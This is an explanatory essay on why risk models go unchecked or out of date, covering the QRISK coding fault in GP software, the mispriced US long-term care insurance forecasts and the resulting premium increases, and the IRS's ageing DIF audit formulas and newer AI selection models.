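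In May, with the calculator still running, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) advised GPs to stop using it and use the website instead, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016). Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reported on 12 May that the MHRA estimated the fault could have affected 35% of practices. The agency then directed TPP to disable the tool. It also told Pulse that it would look into why the tool had stayed on for so long after the first signs of trouble.

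TPP made new code mappings with the regulator and the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the health service's data body. TPP told Pulse that the repaired tool had passed an external validation. MHRA (2016) announced on 9 June that the problem was fixed and judged the overall risk to patients low.

### Finding the patients again

NHS England asked practices to review four groups, in this order:

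1. patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that called for statins whatever their score;
2. patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%;
3. patients on statins whose score had gone from 10% or more to below 10%;
4. patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more.

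The new scores were based on current records. A patient who scored 8% in 2010 was six years older by 2016, so a new score of 12% could be due to the software error, ageing or both. Grant Ingrams of the GPs' committee told Pulse that doctors had to work out whether they would have made a different decision at the time.

The third group was the hardest to advise. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a patient who scored 8% on the drug might have scored 12% without it. Geddes's letter recommended telling these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. They could stay on the statin, or stop and have their risk checked every year. Other patients had changed practices, and the data body had to trace them and send both scores to their new GP.

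TPP put the number of patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. That matches the number of records that practices had to review, so it probably isn't a count of every wrong score since 2009. It also doesn't show how many people had a heart attack that a statin might have prevented. Tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was small, but an average is a poor guide to the effect on patients close to a threshold.

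### Why the yearly checks missed it

QRISK did well in validation throughout these years. In a 2017 test of QRISK2's inputs, the C-statistic was 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men. But researchers calculate these results from research databases with their own programs, so validation doesn't check the scores that GPs see on screen. QResearch also takes its records from practices that use EMIS, a rival to SystmOne, so validation on those records could not reveal a wrong translation into CTV3.

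Refitting could not help either, because each year's new weights went into a calculator that still misread the codes. A better weight for atrial fibrillation is useless if the software doesn't detect that the patient has it.

Even if someone had checked how well SystmOne's scores ranked patients, the result would probably have looked fine. The 2017 paper gives a rough test of this by comparing a model with QRISK2's inputs to one that also uses migraine, steroid use, severe mental illness and several other conditions. The extra conditions raised the C-statistic from 0.879 to 0.880 in women and left it at 0.858 in men. Ignoring several real risk factors therefore barely affects ranking, since few patients have any one of them, but it still matters to those who do. Of the 2.7 million people in the test, 11,554 moved above the 10% threshold when the model included the extra conditions, and 10,948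 moved below it.

Checking calibration would have been a slow way to find the fault, because nobody could fully compare a ten-year prediction made in 2009 with the outcome until 2019, three years after TPP found it. Overestimates and underestimates would also have partly cancelled out in the average.

### Test patients with known answers

A much simpler test would have found the fault years earlier by running the calculator on fictitious patients whose correct scores were already known. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues give six suitable patients with their scores. The test has to start from coded records, because data typed into SystmOne bypassed the faulty mapping.

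A tester would create a fictitious patient in SystmOne, add the code for one condition, let the calculator fill in its own inputs, and compare the score with the one from ClinRisk's original program. The tester would repeat this for every code that counts towards the score. This would take many test patients, since QRISK's definition of rheumatoid arthritis alone includes Felty's syndrome, Caplan's syndrome and adult-onset Still's disease. But a computer can run them all, and the test doesn't require waiting ten years for outcomes.

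The score's developers have to supply the list of codes. TPP said that some codes were missing before it integrated the tool, and its software would have passed a test built from an incomplete list. The test also has to run again in every supplier's software after every change, whether that is new weights, a revised code dictionary or an ordinary software release. When QRISK2 came out, Digital Health reported that EMIS would build it in, while other suppliers would get a software development kit. Each of them could therefore make its own mistakes in connecting it.

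ClinRisk's open-source licence for QRISK3-2017 makes the end user responsible for checking that a copy gives the same results as the original code. It lists altered weights, poor programming and "getting the inputs wrong" as possible causes of error. A GP can't realistically check a program built into commercial software, so in practice the supplier has to, and somebody should ask to see the results. Known-answer tests, which compare a copy's results with the original's, have to run alongside revalidation because they don't detect drift. A calculator that correctly reproduced a model with weights from 1995 would still pass.

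### QRISK3, QR4 and the version in use

QRISK3 added seven inputs, including migraine, lupus, severe mental illness and the variability of blood pressure, and widened the definition of kidney disease. For most people the change made little difference. But NHS Health Check gives the example of a 58-year-old man with severe mental illness who takes antipsychotic drugs. His score is 9.1% with QRISK2 and 10.4% with QRISK3, so only QRISK3 puts him above the threshold. NHS Health Check also explains that each supplier installs the new version on its own release schedule, so neighbouring practices could be using different versions. Old kidney function formulas remain in use in laboratories in much the same way.

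EMIS nearly removed QRISK2 without replacing it. In November 2022 it told GPs that it would remove the calculator, partly because it doubted that the tool worked properly with SNOMED CT, the newer dictionary of clinical codes. Before EMIS made a final decision, NHS England and ClinRisk looked for the same kind of problem as in 2016 by comparing the new codes with the old Read ones, and found "discrepancies". According to Pulse's *EMIS to continue offering QRisk until next year* (2023), they judged that the risk was low and that the benefit of keeping the tool outweighed it, and EMIS kept it.

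In December 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's clinical guidelines, published *Cardiovascular disease* (2023). The guideline recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84, and Pulse reported that it accepts QRISK2 until suppliers update their systems. A month later NHS England drafted a requirement for suppliers to move to QRISK3, *Calculate QRISK®3 Scores* (2024), but left the effective date "TBC". Suppliers would have to provide a log of risks, an online demonstration and proof that the tool is a registered medical device, but not results on test patients.

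In 2023/24, GPs calculated 92% of their risk scores, about 8 million, with QRISK2. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*, from September 2025, reports that the doctors' union blamed the delay on concerns about funding and liability. EMIS had just temporarily disabled QRISK2, so GPs had to type 22 items into the QRISK website by hand. That website now has a notice saying health professionals should not use it for direct patient care.

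Some suppliers are trying to fill the gap. Primary Care IT's *December 2025* (2025) advertises a QRISK3 calculator inside EMIS for the company's customers and describes it as a limited version under a special licence. Ardens refused to build one, and its *QRISK3 calculator* cites the 2016 incident and the risk of doing complex calculations on coded data. NHS England's contract with Endeavour Predict for a cardiovascular risk calculator runs until March 2027 and is worth £34,000 (Contracts Finder, 2024), a small sum for a score that GPs calculate millions of times a year.

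*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) introduced QR4, a successor to QRISK3 from the same team. QR4 adds conditions such as chronic lung disease, Down syndrome and four cancers, and allows for the chance that a patient will die of something else first. QRISK3 ignores that chance, which helps explain why it predicted too many events among the highest-risk patients in England.

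The case for switching to QR4 is weaker than it first appears. In the external test, its C-statistic for women was 0.835, against 0.831 for QRISK3. Among English women, QR4's calibration slope was 0.87 and QRISK3's was 1.00, although the plots of predicted against observed risk favour QR4. Switching would mainly reduce the number of people above the threshold. Of the 84,700 English patients whom QR4 would reclassify, 81,146 would move from high risk to low. NICE's *Review decision* (2025) still quotes the guideline's advice on statins in terms of the QRISK3 score. QR4 is two versions ahead of the score that most GPs were using in 2023/24.

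## Long-term care insurance, forecasts locked into contracts

A GP can use a new version of QRISK on the next patient, but an insurer that sold a policy in 1995 on a bad forecast still has to honour it. For more than 40 years, American insurers have sold cover for nursing homes, assisted living and care at home. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The State of Long-Term Care Insurance* (2025), a policy generally starts paying when its holder needs substantial help with at least two everyday activities, such as bathing and eating, or has a severe cognitive impairment.

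Most claims come after age 80, often decades after the sale. Early premiums exceed claims, and the insurer invests the difference to pay for later care. *Long-Term Care Insurance* (Eaton, 2016), a study for the Society of Actuaries, notes that insurers marketed the early policies as having a level premium for life but did not guarantee it. The policies are typically "guaranteed renewable", which means the insurer can't cancel one while the holder keeps paying but can raise the premium for a whole group of policies if state regulators agree.

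To set the premium, actuaries had to forecast how many buyers would drop the policy, how long the rest would live, how much care they would need and what the investments would earn. These projections run for 50 years or more.

### What a lapse is worth

A policy lapses when the holder gives it up or stops paying for it. Someone whose policy lapses after ten years has usually paid for more risk than the insurer has carried, and the surplus helps pay other people's claims. The more lapses an actuary expects, the lower the premium can be.

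In a hypothetical case, an insurer sells 1,000 policies, nobody dies, and the investments earn nothing. After 20 years of premiums, each remaining policy costs the insurer $50,000.

| | 5% lapse a year | 1% lapse a year |
|---|---|---|
| Policies left after 20 years | 358 | 818 |
| Total claims | $17.9 million | $40.9 million |
| Yearly premium needed from the start | $1,397 | $2,246 |

At the lower lapse rate, more than twice as many people can claim, but the premium rises by only 61% because people who keep their policies also pay premiums for longer.

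Early insurers borrowed their lapse rates from annuities, which seemed a similar product. Eaton averaged the pricing assumptions of six insurers at three dates:

| Assumption | 2000 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse in the first year | 8.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Yearly lapse in the long run | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Investment return | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Premium, with 2000 as 100 | 100 | 125 | 215 |

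All six insurers had sold the product continuously for at least 15 years, so the sample excludes those that stopped selling it, whose pricing may have been worse. The industry initially assumed a rate of about 4% a year, but the actual rate was closer to 1% (Medical Xpress, 2023).

Actual lapse rates show the same decline, though they are higher. ThinkAdvisor's *LTC Claims Doubled From 2001 To 2005, SOA Finds* (2008) gives rates of 7.4% from the Society of Actuaries' 2002 report and 5.5% from its next one, which covered 1985 to 2005. LIMRA (2016), an insurance research association, found 3.6% for 2008 to 2011. These figures average new and old policies, and new buyers drop their policies more often, so some of the decline reflects policies getting older. The averaging also means that none of the figures is the long-run rate an actuary needs.

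The other assumptions were wrong too. In 2000, many insurers still estimated the need for care from a 1985 survey of nursing homes. By 2014, the six insurers expected claims to cost about 54% more than they had expected in 2000. People lived longer than expected, which has the same effect as fewer lapses. Investments also earned less, which made the other errors worse because the money set aside for a larger number of claims grew more slowly.

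### Checking every year without the answer

Insurers checked these forecasts. In the *Long-Term Care Rate Increase Survey* (2016) by Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, 80% of the 26 companies analysed their experience every year and another 13% did so more often. But claims arrive 20 or more years after the sale, so for a long time insurers learned little about them from the yearly analyses. Eaton found that insurers had 70 times as much claims experience at the oldest ages in 2014 as in 2000.

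Insurers can count lapses from the first year, so they could have found the error in that assumption sooner. But a company with five years of data knows only how buyers behave in their first five years, and most of the financial damage comes from the long-run rate. Regulators may also reject an early request for higher premiums because the data are too thin. Every company in Milliman's survey with a recent filing had more than five years of experience before its first request, which most commonly came six to ten years after the first sale.

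Experience studies pool the records of many insurers to get around the shortage of data, but they take years. *Individual Long-Term Care Policy Persistency* (Shaughnessy and Tewksbury, 2021) used records from 18 companies covering 2000 to 2016. The Society of Actuaries asked for the data in May 2018, other researchers first checked them for a study of claims, and the lapse results came out in 2021, when the newest records were about five years old. The next study, which LIMRA (2025) announced with the Society and the regulators' association, will include records through 2023. Thirteen insurers with two-thirds of the market had joined by August 2025.

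The pooled records are also flawed because an insurer without a death certificate may record a death as a lapse, as a working group of the American Academy of Actuaries found. Suppose 10 of 1,000 policyholders lapse and 20 die in one year, but the insurer records five of the deaths as lapses. The lapse rate looks like 1.5% instead of 1%. An actuary who combines that 1.5% with a 2% death rate from a standard table counts the five deaths twice and predicts too few remaining policyholders. Shaughnessy and Tewksbury saw signs of misrecorded deaths in their data, especially in the earlier years. Most companies now check recent terminations against outside death records.

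### The regulators' yearly test

State regulators supervise American insurers and write model rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Their main yearly check is a test of reserves, the money an insurer holds for future claims. Actuarial Guideline 51, NAIC's *The Application of Asset Adequacy Testing to Long-Term Care Insurance Reserves*, has applied to this test since the accounts for 2017, when insurers had been selling long-term care policies for over 30 years. Regulators wrote it because companies were testing their reserves in different ways and the existing rules did not reassure them.

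Each insurer covering more than 10,000 people must now project its long-term care business separately, under moderately unfavourable assumptions. It must list its lapse rates in a table, with supporting evidence, and document any important assumption that has changed significantly since the previous year. It may count on future premium increases only if management has approved a documented plan that it is highly likely to carry out.

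For the 2018 accounts, regulators also asked every insurer to value the same eight imaginary policies, using a common lapse rate of 0.5%, a common mortality table and a 4% discount rate, so that any differences would come from the companies' assumptions about care. Nobody knows the correct values, unlike when a QRISK calculator is run on test patients, so the comparison can only identify an insurer that is far from the others. It would miss an error shared by the whole industry, such as the earlier lapse assumption.

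Insurers submitted about 50 AG 51 filings for the first year, and the industry's reserves were roughly $140 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *AG 51 Gives State Regulators a Window Into LTCI Issuer Finances* (2019). The filings are confidential, so policyholders can't see how reliable the forecast behind their policy is.

### Repricing a promise

An insurer that finds its forecast wrong can stop selling the policy, but it can't cancel those it has already sold. For those, it can only raise the premium or persuade holders to accept less cover. Of the 26 companies in Milliman's survey, 24 had filed for at least one premium increase, and all 24 gave low lapse rates as a reason.

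Waiting makes the increase larger because fewer years of premiums remain to cover the gap. If the insurer in the invented example charged $1,397 a year and lapses turned out to be 1%, correcting the premium after ten years would raise it 128%, to $3,184 a year for the remaining ten. Waiting 15 years would raise it 262%, to about $5,060. Milliman warns that a five-year delay may double the increase. Even so, according to the American Academy of Actuaries, insurers generally requested smaller early increases than they needed, partly so that policyholders and regulators would accept them.

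In the worst cases, premium increases cannot realistically cover the shortfall. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Nebraska sold 2,880 policies between 1998 and 2004. ThinkAdvisor (2019) reports that the insurer's actuaries could have justified a 1,331% increase, to about 14 times the existing premium, if the aim were to pay out 60% of premiums in claims. They asked for an average increase of about 247%. At that point, even after deaths, 1,853 people (64% of the original buyers) still had their policies.

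In *KIC LTC2 Rate Increase Filing* (Lovaas, Sample and colleagues, 2022), Continental General asked Virginia to approve a 75% premium increase on policies it no longer sold. The increase affected 485 people who paid about $2,900 a year on average, and most of the company's Virginia policyholders were over 70. The state's actuary compared the losses the company could expect under its original assumptions, under current ones, and under current ones with the higher premium. The state first recommended the full increase for policies without inflation protection and none for the others. Five months later it agreed to 75% for everyone, spread over three years, which takes the average premium to about $5,100.

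Regulators have tried to prevent such increases. The Washington Administrative Code's *Initial rate filing requirements* requires an actuary to certify that a new policy's premium is expected to last for the life of the policy without increases, even if experience is moderately unfavourable. An insurer that later asks for an increase must certify that it expects no further ones. The NAIC's first "rate stabilization" model rule dates from 2000, but large increases followed for more than a decade. Certification forces actuaries to add a safety margin, but premiums can still be too low if the forecast is wrong by more than that margin.

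### Lost pricing records

Checking a forecast requires a record of the original, and the NAIC's 2014 model rule uses that original forecast to limit premium increases. The American Academy of Actuaries (2019) explains that an insurer requesting an increase may not count past claims above the level it originally expected, so it has to absorb that part of the loss. The rule covers only policies sold after a state adopts it, but the Academy thought it could be reasonable to apply it to older ones.

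Milliman reports that insurers sometimes no longer have the documents recording their original expectations, which become unavailable as time passes or as one insurer buys another's policies. Some companies substitute the assumptions from their financial accounts. Others build a new projection that reproduces the initial ratio of claims to premiums, or work from sample policies or whatever pricing memorandum survives. Milliman does not say how many companies are affected.

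The reconstruction determines who bears the loss. Suppose an insurer originally expected $60 million in claims on a group of policies and has paid $100 million. Only $60 million counts towards a premium increase. If the records are lost and the insurer's reconstruction gives $80 million, another $20 million counts, and policyholders may end up paying for it. The insurer produces this figure and gains if it is higher, and a regulator without the original forecast can judge only whether it looks plausible.

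Old policies often change hands several times. Senior Health Insurance Company of Pennsylvania holds policies first sold by four other insurers, which merged into or were bought by its predecessor, Conseco Senior Health, between 1997 and 2000, according to NOLHGA's *Senior Health Insurance Company of Pennsylvania*. NOLHGA is the national organisation of the state funds that protect customers of failed insurers. Conseco stopped selling policies and began running the business down in 2003, and the present company took over in 2008. InsuranceNewsNet's *Pennsylvania Moves To Place Health Insurer In Rehabilitation* puts the company's 2018 shortfall at $447 million. A court placed the company under state control in January 2020. To find out why one of the original insurers assumed a particular lapse rate, an actuary would have to trace the decision back through all these owners.

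### Penn Treaty

Penn Treaty helped create the long-term care insurance market and sold policies from the 1980s until 2008. At its peak in 2000 it had about 250,000 policies and $363 million a year in premiums, but it had set premiums too low and struggled to raise them enough (ThinkAdvisor, 2017). The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania later explained that the reserves were too small because many of the policies dated from before 2001 and had generous benefits, claims rose as assisted living spread, and forecasts of how many people would keep their policies and how much they would claim were wrong.

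Pennsylvania took control of the company in 2009 and asked the court that October for permission to liquidate it. The court approved the liquidation on 1 March 2017. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner counted 76,000 remaining policyholders nationwide.

After the company was liquidated, state guaranty associations took over its policies and continued the coverage, up to limits set by state law. Someone still has to forecast how many policyholders will need care, and for how long.

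### Who should pay for the error

One argument for raising premiums is that an insurer that charges too little may fail and leave its customers with the guaranty associations' limited cover, as Penn Treaty did. Milliman adds that low interest rates would also have hurt people who had saved for their own care. Jesse Slome, who heads an industry association, argues in InsuranceNewsNet's *Birth of LTCi* that the assumptions were reasonable when insurers made them.

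That defence is stronger for 1985 than for 2000. By 2000, insurers had some 15 years of lapse records, and competition was keeping premiums low, with the most expensive insurer charging twice as much as the cheapest. Eaton also built a model to estimate how likely future premium increases were, given what was known at each date. For policies priced in 2000, it gave a 40% chance of widespread increases averaging 34%. The model is a later reconstruction that relies on judgement. It also leaves out interest rates, so the real risk was probably higher. An honest seller in 2000 would have told buyers about this risk.

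Policyholders object that insurers changed the deal after collecting their premiums for decades. *Disparities in Long-Term Care Insurance Access* (Killelea, 2026), a report written for consumer representatives to the NAIC, includes an interview with a policyholder who said that premium increases had roughly followed the cost of living for about 17 years before a large one arrived. The report describes the offer of reduced benefits as a perceived "bait and switch". It also cites NAIC research that people often choose between higher premiums and lower benefits without fully understanding the trade-off. Anyone who refuses both and cancels at 83 is unlikely to find another insurer.

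These arguments confuse what holders should pay in future with who should bear past losses. In the invented example, an insurer that had known the true lapse rate would have charged $2,246 from the start. Raising the premium to that level after ten years makes holders pay the correct price from then on and leaves the insurer with a loss of about $8.1 million from earlier undercharging. Raising it to $3,184 also passes that loss to holders. The first increase is much easier to defend, because holders did not make the forecast. Actuaries call the lower figure the "if-knew" premium, and the NAIC has chosen the "Blended If-Knew" method for its joint reviews of increases across states. Methods and caps still vary by state, so people with identical policies can pay very different premiums.

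### The market in 2026

Insurers paid about $16 billion in claims in 2023, and Milliman expects the yearly total to peak at $42 billion in 2041, according to Killelea. Most of the claims that will test these forecasts are therefore still to come. Only 3% of Americans aged 50 and over have long-term care insurance. Sales of traditional policies had fallen to 49,000 a year by 2020, and products that combine care benefits with life insurance or an annuity have outsold them since around 2014.

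Long-term care premiums are still rising. ABC7 New York's *Senior New Yorker fighting back against insurance industry amid steep premium hikes* (2026) describes an 83-year-old whose premium is going up by almost 100% over four years. IANS's *US retirees face rising care insurance bills* (2026) describes a Michigan couple who must choose between less cover and a 92% increase, which would take their combined premium to $10,826 a year in 2029. In November 2026 the US government extended its ban on new members joining the long-term care scheme for federal employees by two years, to six in total (Federal News Network, *Federal long-term care insurance program to remain suspended for another two years*, 2026).

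New policies are less exposed to the old mistake of overestimating lapse rates, because actual lapses cannot fall far below an assumed rate of 0.7%. In Eaton's model, policies priced in 2014 have a 10% chance of a premium increase. But Eaton wrote partly to reassure insurers and agents, and the model does not allow for a lasting change in how long people live or how much care they need.

### Tables with a successor

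Mortality tables are the part of this forecast that regulators know how to replace. These tables list the chance of dying within a year at each age, and regulators name the one that insurers must use for their minimum reserves. In the table that regulators supplied for the 2018 test, a woman who bought a policy at 55 has a 0.2% chance of dying in the policy's first year and a 1.1% chance in its twentieth.

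Regulators replace mortality tables through an orderly but slow process. Milliman's *Long-Term Care Insurance Valuation* (2009) found that a table from 1994 was still the most common choice for new policies, because the regulation named it. Actuaries presented a replacement based on a 2012 table to regulators in November 2021 (American Academy of Actuaries, *Long-Term Care Insurance (LTC) Mortality and Lapse Study*, 2021), and in 2023 regulators were still drafting it into their manual, along with new lapse rates. Although the old table was out of date for years, it had a name, a date and a public body responsible for its successor, unlike an individual company's lapse assumption.

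Nobody had done the same for claims. A working group of the American Academy of Actuaries and the Society of Actuaries tried to build a standard table of how often policyholders need care and for how long. Only eight companies had usable data on policies covering nursing homes alone, and only five had it for policies covering home care alone. The group judged that this was too little data to represent the industry and recommended suspending the work until better data was available.

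## Tax audit scores built on old survey data

Long-term care insurers had to wait decades for the claims that would test their forecasts. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can get outcome data much sooner by auditing taxpayers at random and recording what they should have paid. But these audits are expensive and unpopular, and the IRS could not get support for them for most of the 1990s.

The IRS needs survey data for the discriminant function, or DIF, a score it has used since 1969 to choose returns for audit. A computer calculates the score from entries on the return and the ratios between them. According to *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the score predicts how likely an audit is to change the tax significantly. It doesn't identify the suspect entry or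 account for the cost of the audit. Examiners review the returns from the highest score down and drop those that don't look worth pursuing.

Before 1969, the IRS relied largely on auditors' judgement to choose which returns to audit. *Tax Administration* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites IRS figures for the improvement since then. The no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was, fell from over 46% in 1969 to about 15% in 1992.

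The IRS keeps the formulas secret because a taxpayer who knew the weights could prepare a return to get a low score. This means outside researchers can't recompute the score on their own data the way they could with EuroSCORE. The IRS and the government's auditors have to check it instead, and they black out parts of what they publish.

To fit a formula, the IRS audits a random sample of returns line by line and separates those that were worth auditing from the rest. In the 1990s, the dividing line ranged from $500 in adjustments for some individuals to $10,000 for some businesses. Discriminant analysis, which gives the score its name, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The IRS wanted at least 500 worthwhile returns of each type. If one in ten returns of a given type is worth auditing, finding 500 takes about 5,000 random audits of that type.

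### Thirteen years on 1988 returns

The IRS ran these surveys on individuals' returns for 1979, 1982, 1985 and 1988, and refitted the formulas about every three years. It planned its largest survey yet for 1994 returns, with 152,534 audits. GAO estimated that the survey would cost $558 million in staff and another $1,452 million in revenue lost because examiners collect less from random returns than from suspicious ones. Congress, taxpayer groups and paid preparers objected to the cost and the burden. The IRS postponed the survey indefinitely in October 1995.

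GAO suggested cheaper versions. One with 33,388 returns, at $153 million in staff costs, would still have been enough to refit the formulas for corporations and sole proprietors. But the IRS failed three times in the 1990s to win support for a survey, according to Bennett's IRS paper, *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program’s Reporting Compliance Study*. In 2000 the agency set up the National Research Program, which sampled about 46,000 individual returns for 2001. To reduce the burden on taxpayers, examiners first checked each return against records the IRS already had. They accepted 5.5% as accurate from this check, but 89% still went to a face-to-face audit.

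The IRS used formulas fitted to 1988 returns to select returns for audit for 13 years, from January 1993 until new formulas replaced them in January 2006. Even when the IRS kept to its schedule, the data behind the newest formula was about four years older than the returns it scored. By 2005 the gap was 16 years.

The IRS had been stricter about old data for other taxpayers. In 1996 GAO reported that the IRS did not use DIF scores for partnerships and S corporations (companies whose owners pay the tax on their profits) because the underlying audits were too old. Those audits covered returns filed in 1982 and 1985, so they were more recent in 1996 than the 1988 data would be in 2005.

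Taxpayers' mistakes changed in the meantime. On 1988 returns, examiners corrected interest income most often, on 15.5 million returns by Bennett's estimate, and cash gifts to charity on 11.1 million. On 2001 returns, they would have corrected interest on 13.6 million and cash gifts on 17.0 million. It is unclear how much worse the selection of returns became. IRS officials told GAO that they expected the formulas to become less effective by about 1998 and planned to monitor them, but the results of ordinary audits don't reliably show how well the formulas work.

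### Why ordinary audits can't refit the formula

The IRS already audits many thousands of returns a year, and using those results to update its scoring formulas would cost almost nothing extra. GAO considered the idea in 1996, and IRS officials replied that it would not work because the IRS had not selected those returns at random.

In an invented example, a tax office receives 100,000 returns, 10,000 from restaurant owners and 90,000 from employees. A random survey finds serious errors in 30% of the restaurant returns and 2% of the others. The scoring formula therefore gives restaurant returns the highest scores, and the office audits 1,000 of them and finds serious errors in 300. Ten years later, 20,000 employees claim a new deduction, and 18,000 of them aren't entitled to it.

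The office audits another 1,000 restaurants and again finds 300 errors, so the formula seems to work as well as before. Audits of people claiming the new deduction would find errors 90% of the time, but the office has not audited any of them, so refitting the formula on the existing audits would add no information about them. A random sample of 1,000 returns would include about 200 claimants, about 180 of them with errors.

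This is selection bias, and lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse. IRS staff also filter the returns a second time. TIGTA found that in fiscal year 2016 the IRS closed 30% of the DIF returns sent for audit by its revenue agents without examining them. The IRS does not track these returns by score, so nobody can tell whether staff were right to drop them.

Random audits avoid the bias, but in 2016 they took 22% of the time that revenue agents spent on individuals' returns, up from 8% two years earlier. They brought in an average of $6,882 each, compared with $33,771 for audits chosen by DIF combined with a smaller group of miscellaneous audits.

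### The inspector general's test

In a 2019 report, TIGTA tested whether higher scores led to larger tax bills. It examined 3,430 individual returns filed in 2015 that the IRS had chosen by DIF and revenue agents had finished examining by June 2017. It divided each of 11 classes of return into four bands by score. In seven classes, the band with the highest scores did not produce the highest average tax.

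The IRS objected that the test covered too short a period, wrongly used four bands, and left out audits by less senior examiners. TIGTA repeated the test on about 41,000 returns in 20 equal bands. This time the top band failed to come first in nine of the 11 classes, or in seven after TIGTA capped extreme results.

That sounds damning, but the test is harsh. The top band has to beat 19 others, and a few large audits can decide which band wins. With a useless score, the top band would come first in about one class in 20. Four of the classes show how differently the score performed:

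| Class | Returns | Average tax, lowest band | Average tax, highest band | Best band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9,771 | $3,921 | $11,151 | 20th |
| C | 6,226 | $3,421 | $7,200 | 15th |
| A | 1,343 | $3,610 | $2,933 | 1st |
| H | 115 | $10,662 | $2,307 | 8th |

Class C counts as a failure although its average more than doubles from the lowest band to the highest. Class H has about six returns in each band, too few for its result to mean much. Class A is a better reason for concern because its average hardly changes with the score. TIGTA also measured dollars, whereas the formula predicts the chance of a significant change. All these returns already had high scores. IRS researchers said that audited returns come from the top 2 to 3% of each class, where there is much less difference for a score to detect.

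TIGTA recommended that the IRS study its audit results to see whether it could align the scores more closely with the tax collected. The IRS refused. It said it regularly updates the models from the random audits and had replaced the formulas for 10 of the 11 classes since the year TIGTA examined, so the findings were of no use for the current formulas. TIGTA replied that the IRS was validating its formulas with the same random audits it had used to build them.

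Ordinary audits can't supply new weights, for the reasons the IRS gave in 1996, but they can show that a score has stopped working among the returns the IRS audits, as it may have in class A. The IRS could have repeated this revalidation every year on the new formulas at little cost.

### The Dependent Database and its rules from 2001

A second system, the Dependent Database, selects most audits of people who claim refundable tax credits, many of whom have low incomes. It checks returns against a set of rules and two outside databases, one of child support cases and one that links children's social security numbers to their parents'. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that some of the system's risk scores varied by sex and that nobody had updated them since the system started in 2001.

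The IRS gave GAO a 2001 file that contained tests of how well the rules worked but no justification for choosing them. IRS officials said most of the rules check whether a taxpayer qualifies for a credit, and that they had regularly evaluated the rules' performance. Staff met every year to review the system, but GAO found no evidence that they had ever gone through all the rules and filters. A reviewer in 2024 could therefore see that a score differed for men and women but had no record of why.

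A newer part of the system, from 2009, ranked the returns that broke a rule. It had 44 rules that predicted an error, each with a confidence value, and combined them so that breaking an additional rule could lower a return's score. With an average, for example, a return that breaks one rule with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9, and one that also breaks a rule with a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.7. The IRS replaced this part with a machine-learning model in 2024.

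The main check on the system, the no-change rate, is flawed because the IRS withholds the credit and counts the audit as a change when a taxpayer doesn't answer its letters. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the system's audits ended this way. If 60 of 100 audits find an error, ten find none and 30 get no reply, the IRS would report a no-change rate of 10%, but the rate among people who replied would be 14%. A rule that tends to pick people who move often and miss their mail would therefore look good even if it found few errors.

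IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply to audits. In the pilot of the 2024 model, the no-change rate was lower, but many of the audits the model selected ended in default, a category that includes audits that received no reply. IRS officials said earlier research did not suggest that many people who fail to respond are entitled to the credit. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the rate without these cases.

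### A model that needs no audit results

DIF was still the current method for individual returns in May 2025, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). Returns selected with DIF accounted for about 29% of the field audits closed in 2023. By May 2025, an AI model had already taken over the part of the examiners' work on those returns that involved picking the three entries most worth questioning, which freed 14 people to do audits.

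The IRS began developing a possible successor to DIF around January 2020. It consists of two AI models that learn from the current year's returns, without any audit results. The first predicts the amount on each line of a return from the other lines and flags large differences between the predicted and reported amounts. The second adds up the risk into a score for the whole return.

This means the model can be fitted without random audits, and the IRS can retrain it several times in a filing season. But an unusual return can be honest, and only an audit can show that. In the pilot, the new model raised more tax per hour than the existing method but also led to more audits that found nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to use it.

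TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its deployed AI models did better than the methods they replaced. One model has chosen mid-sized companies' returns for audit since March 2021, but four years later the responsible division had no specific data on the results. The IRS agreed to set up monitoring for its models, "subject to staffing constraints".

### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

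The IRS shrank from about 103,000 employees to 77,000 between January and May 2025 (TIGTA, 2025). The division that runs DIF audits started no new ones from March until the fiscal year ended in September (Taxgirl, 2026). The IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in 2024 to 17,517 by January 2026. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports audit revenue of $6.5 billion for 2025, down from about $10 billion.

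The research group that builds the DIF formulas also lost people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 63 of the group's employees who worked on AI, about 10% of the group, left or went on long-term leave in early 2025, though the IRS later rehired some. Three directors resigned, and senior officials said such departures took much of the agency's institutional knowledge of AI. When the Treasury asked the group to justify its contracts, it struggled to answer some questions because the procurement staff who knew the details had gone. GAO warned that because the departures came at short notice, the remaining staff might have trouble telling which projects were active, paused or cancelled.

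There is little evidence about the DIF formulas themselves. GAO counted people who worked on AI, and IRS management doesn't regard DIF as AI, so the 63 may not include the people who maintain it. It is not known how many of those maintainers are left or what they wrote down. The Dependent Database is firmer evidence of lost knowledge, but its missing explanations date from long before the cuts. The IRS is developing AI tools that read its oldest program code and describe what it does. Such a tool could recover a rule from the code, but the code may not include the reason someone chose it in 2001.

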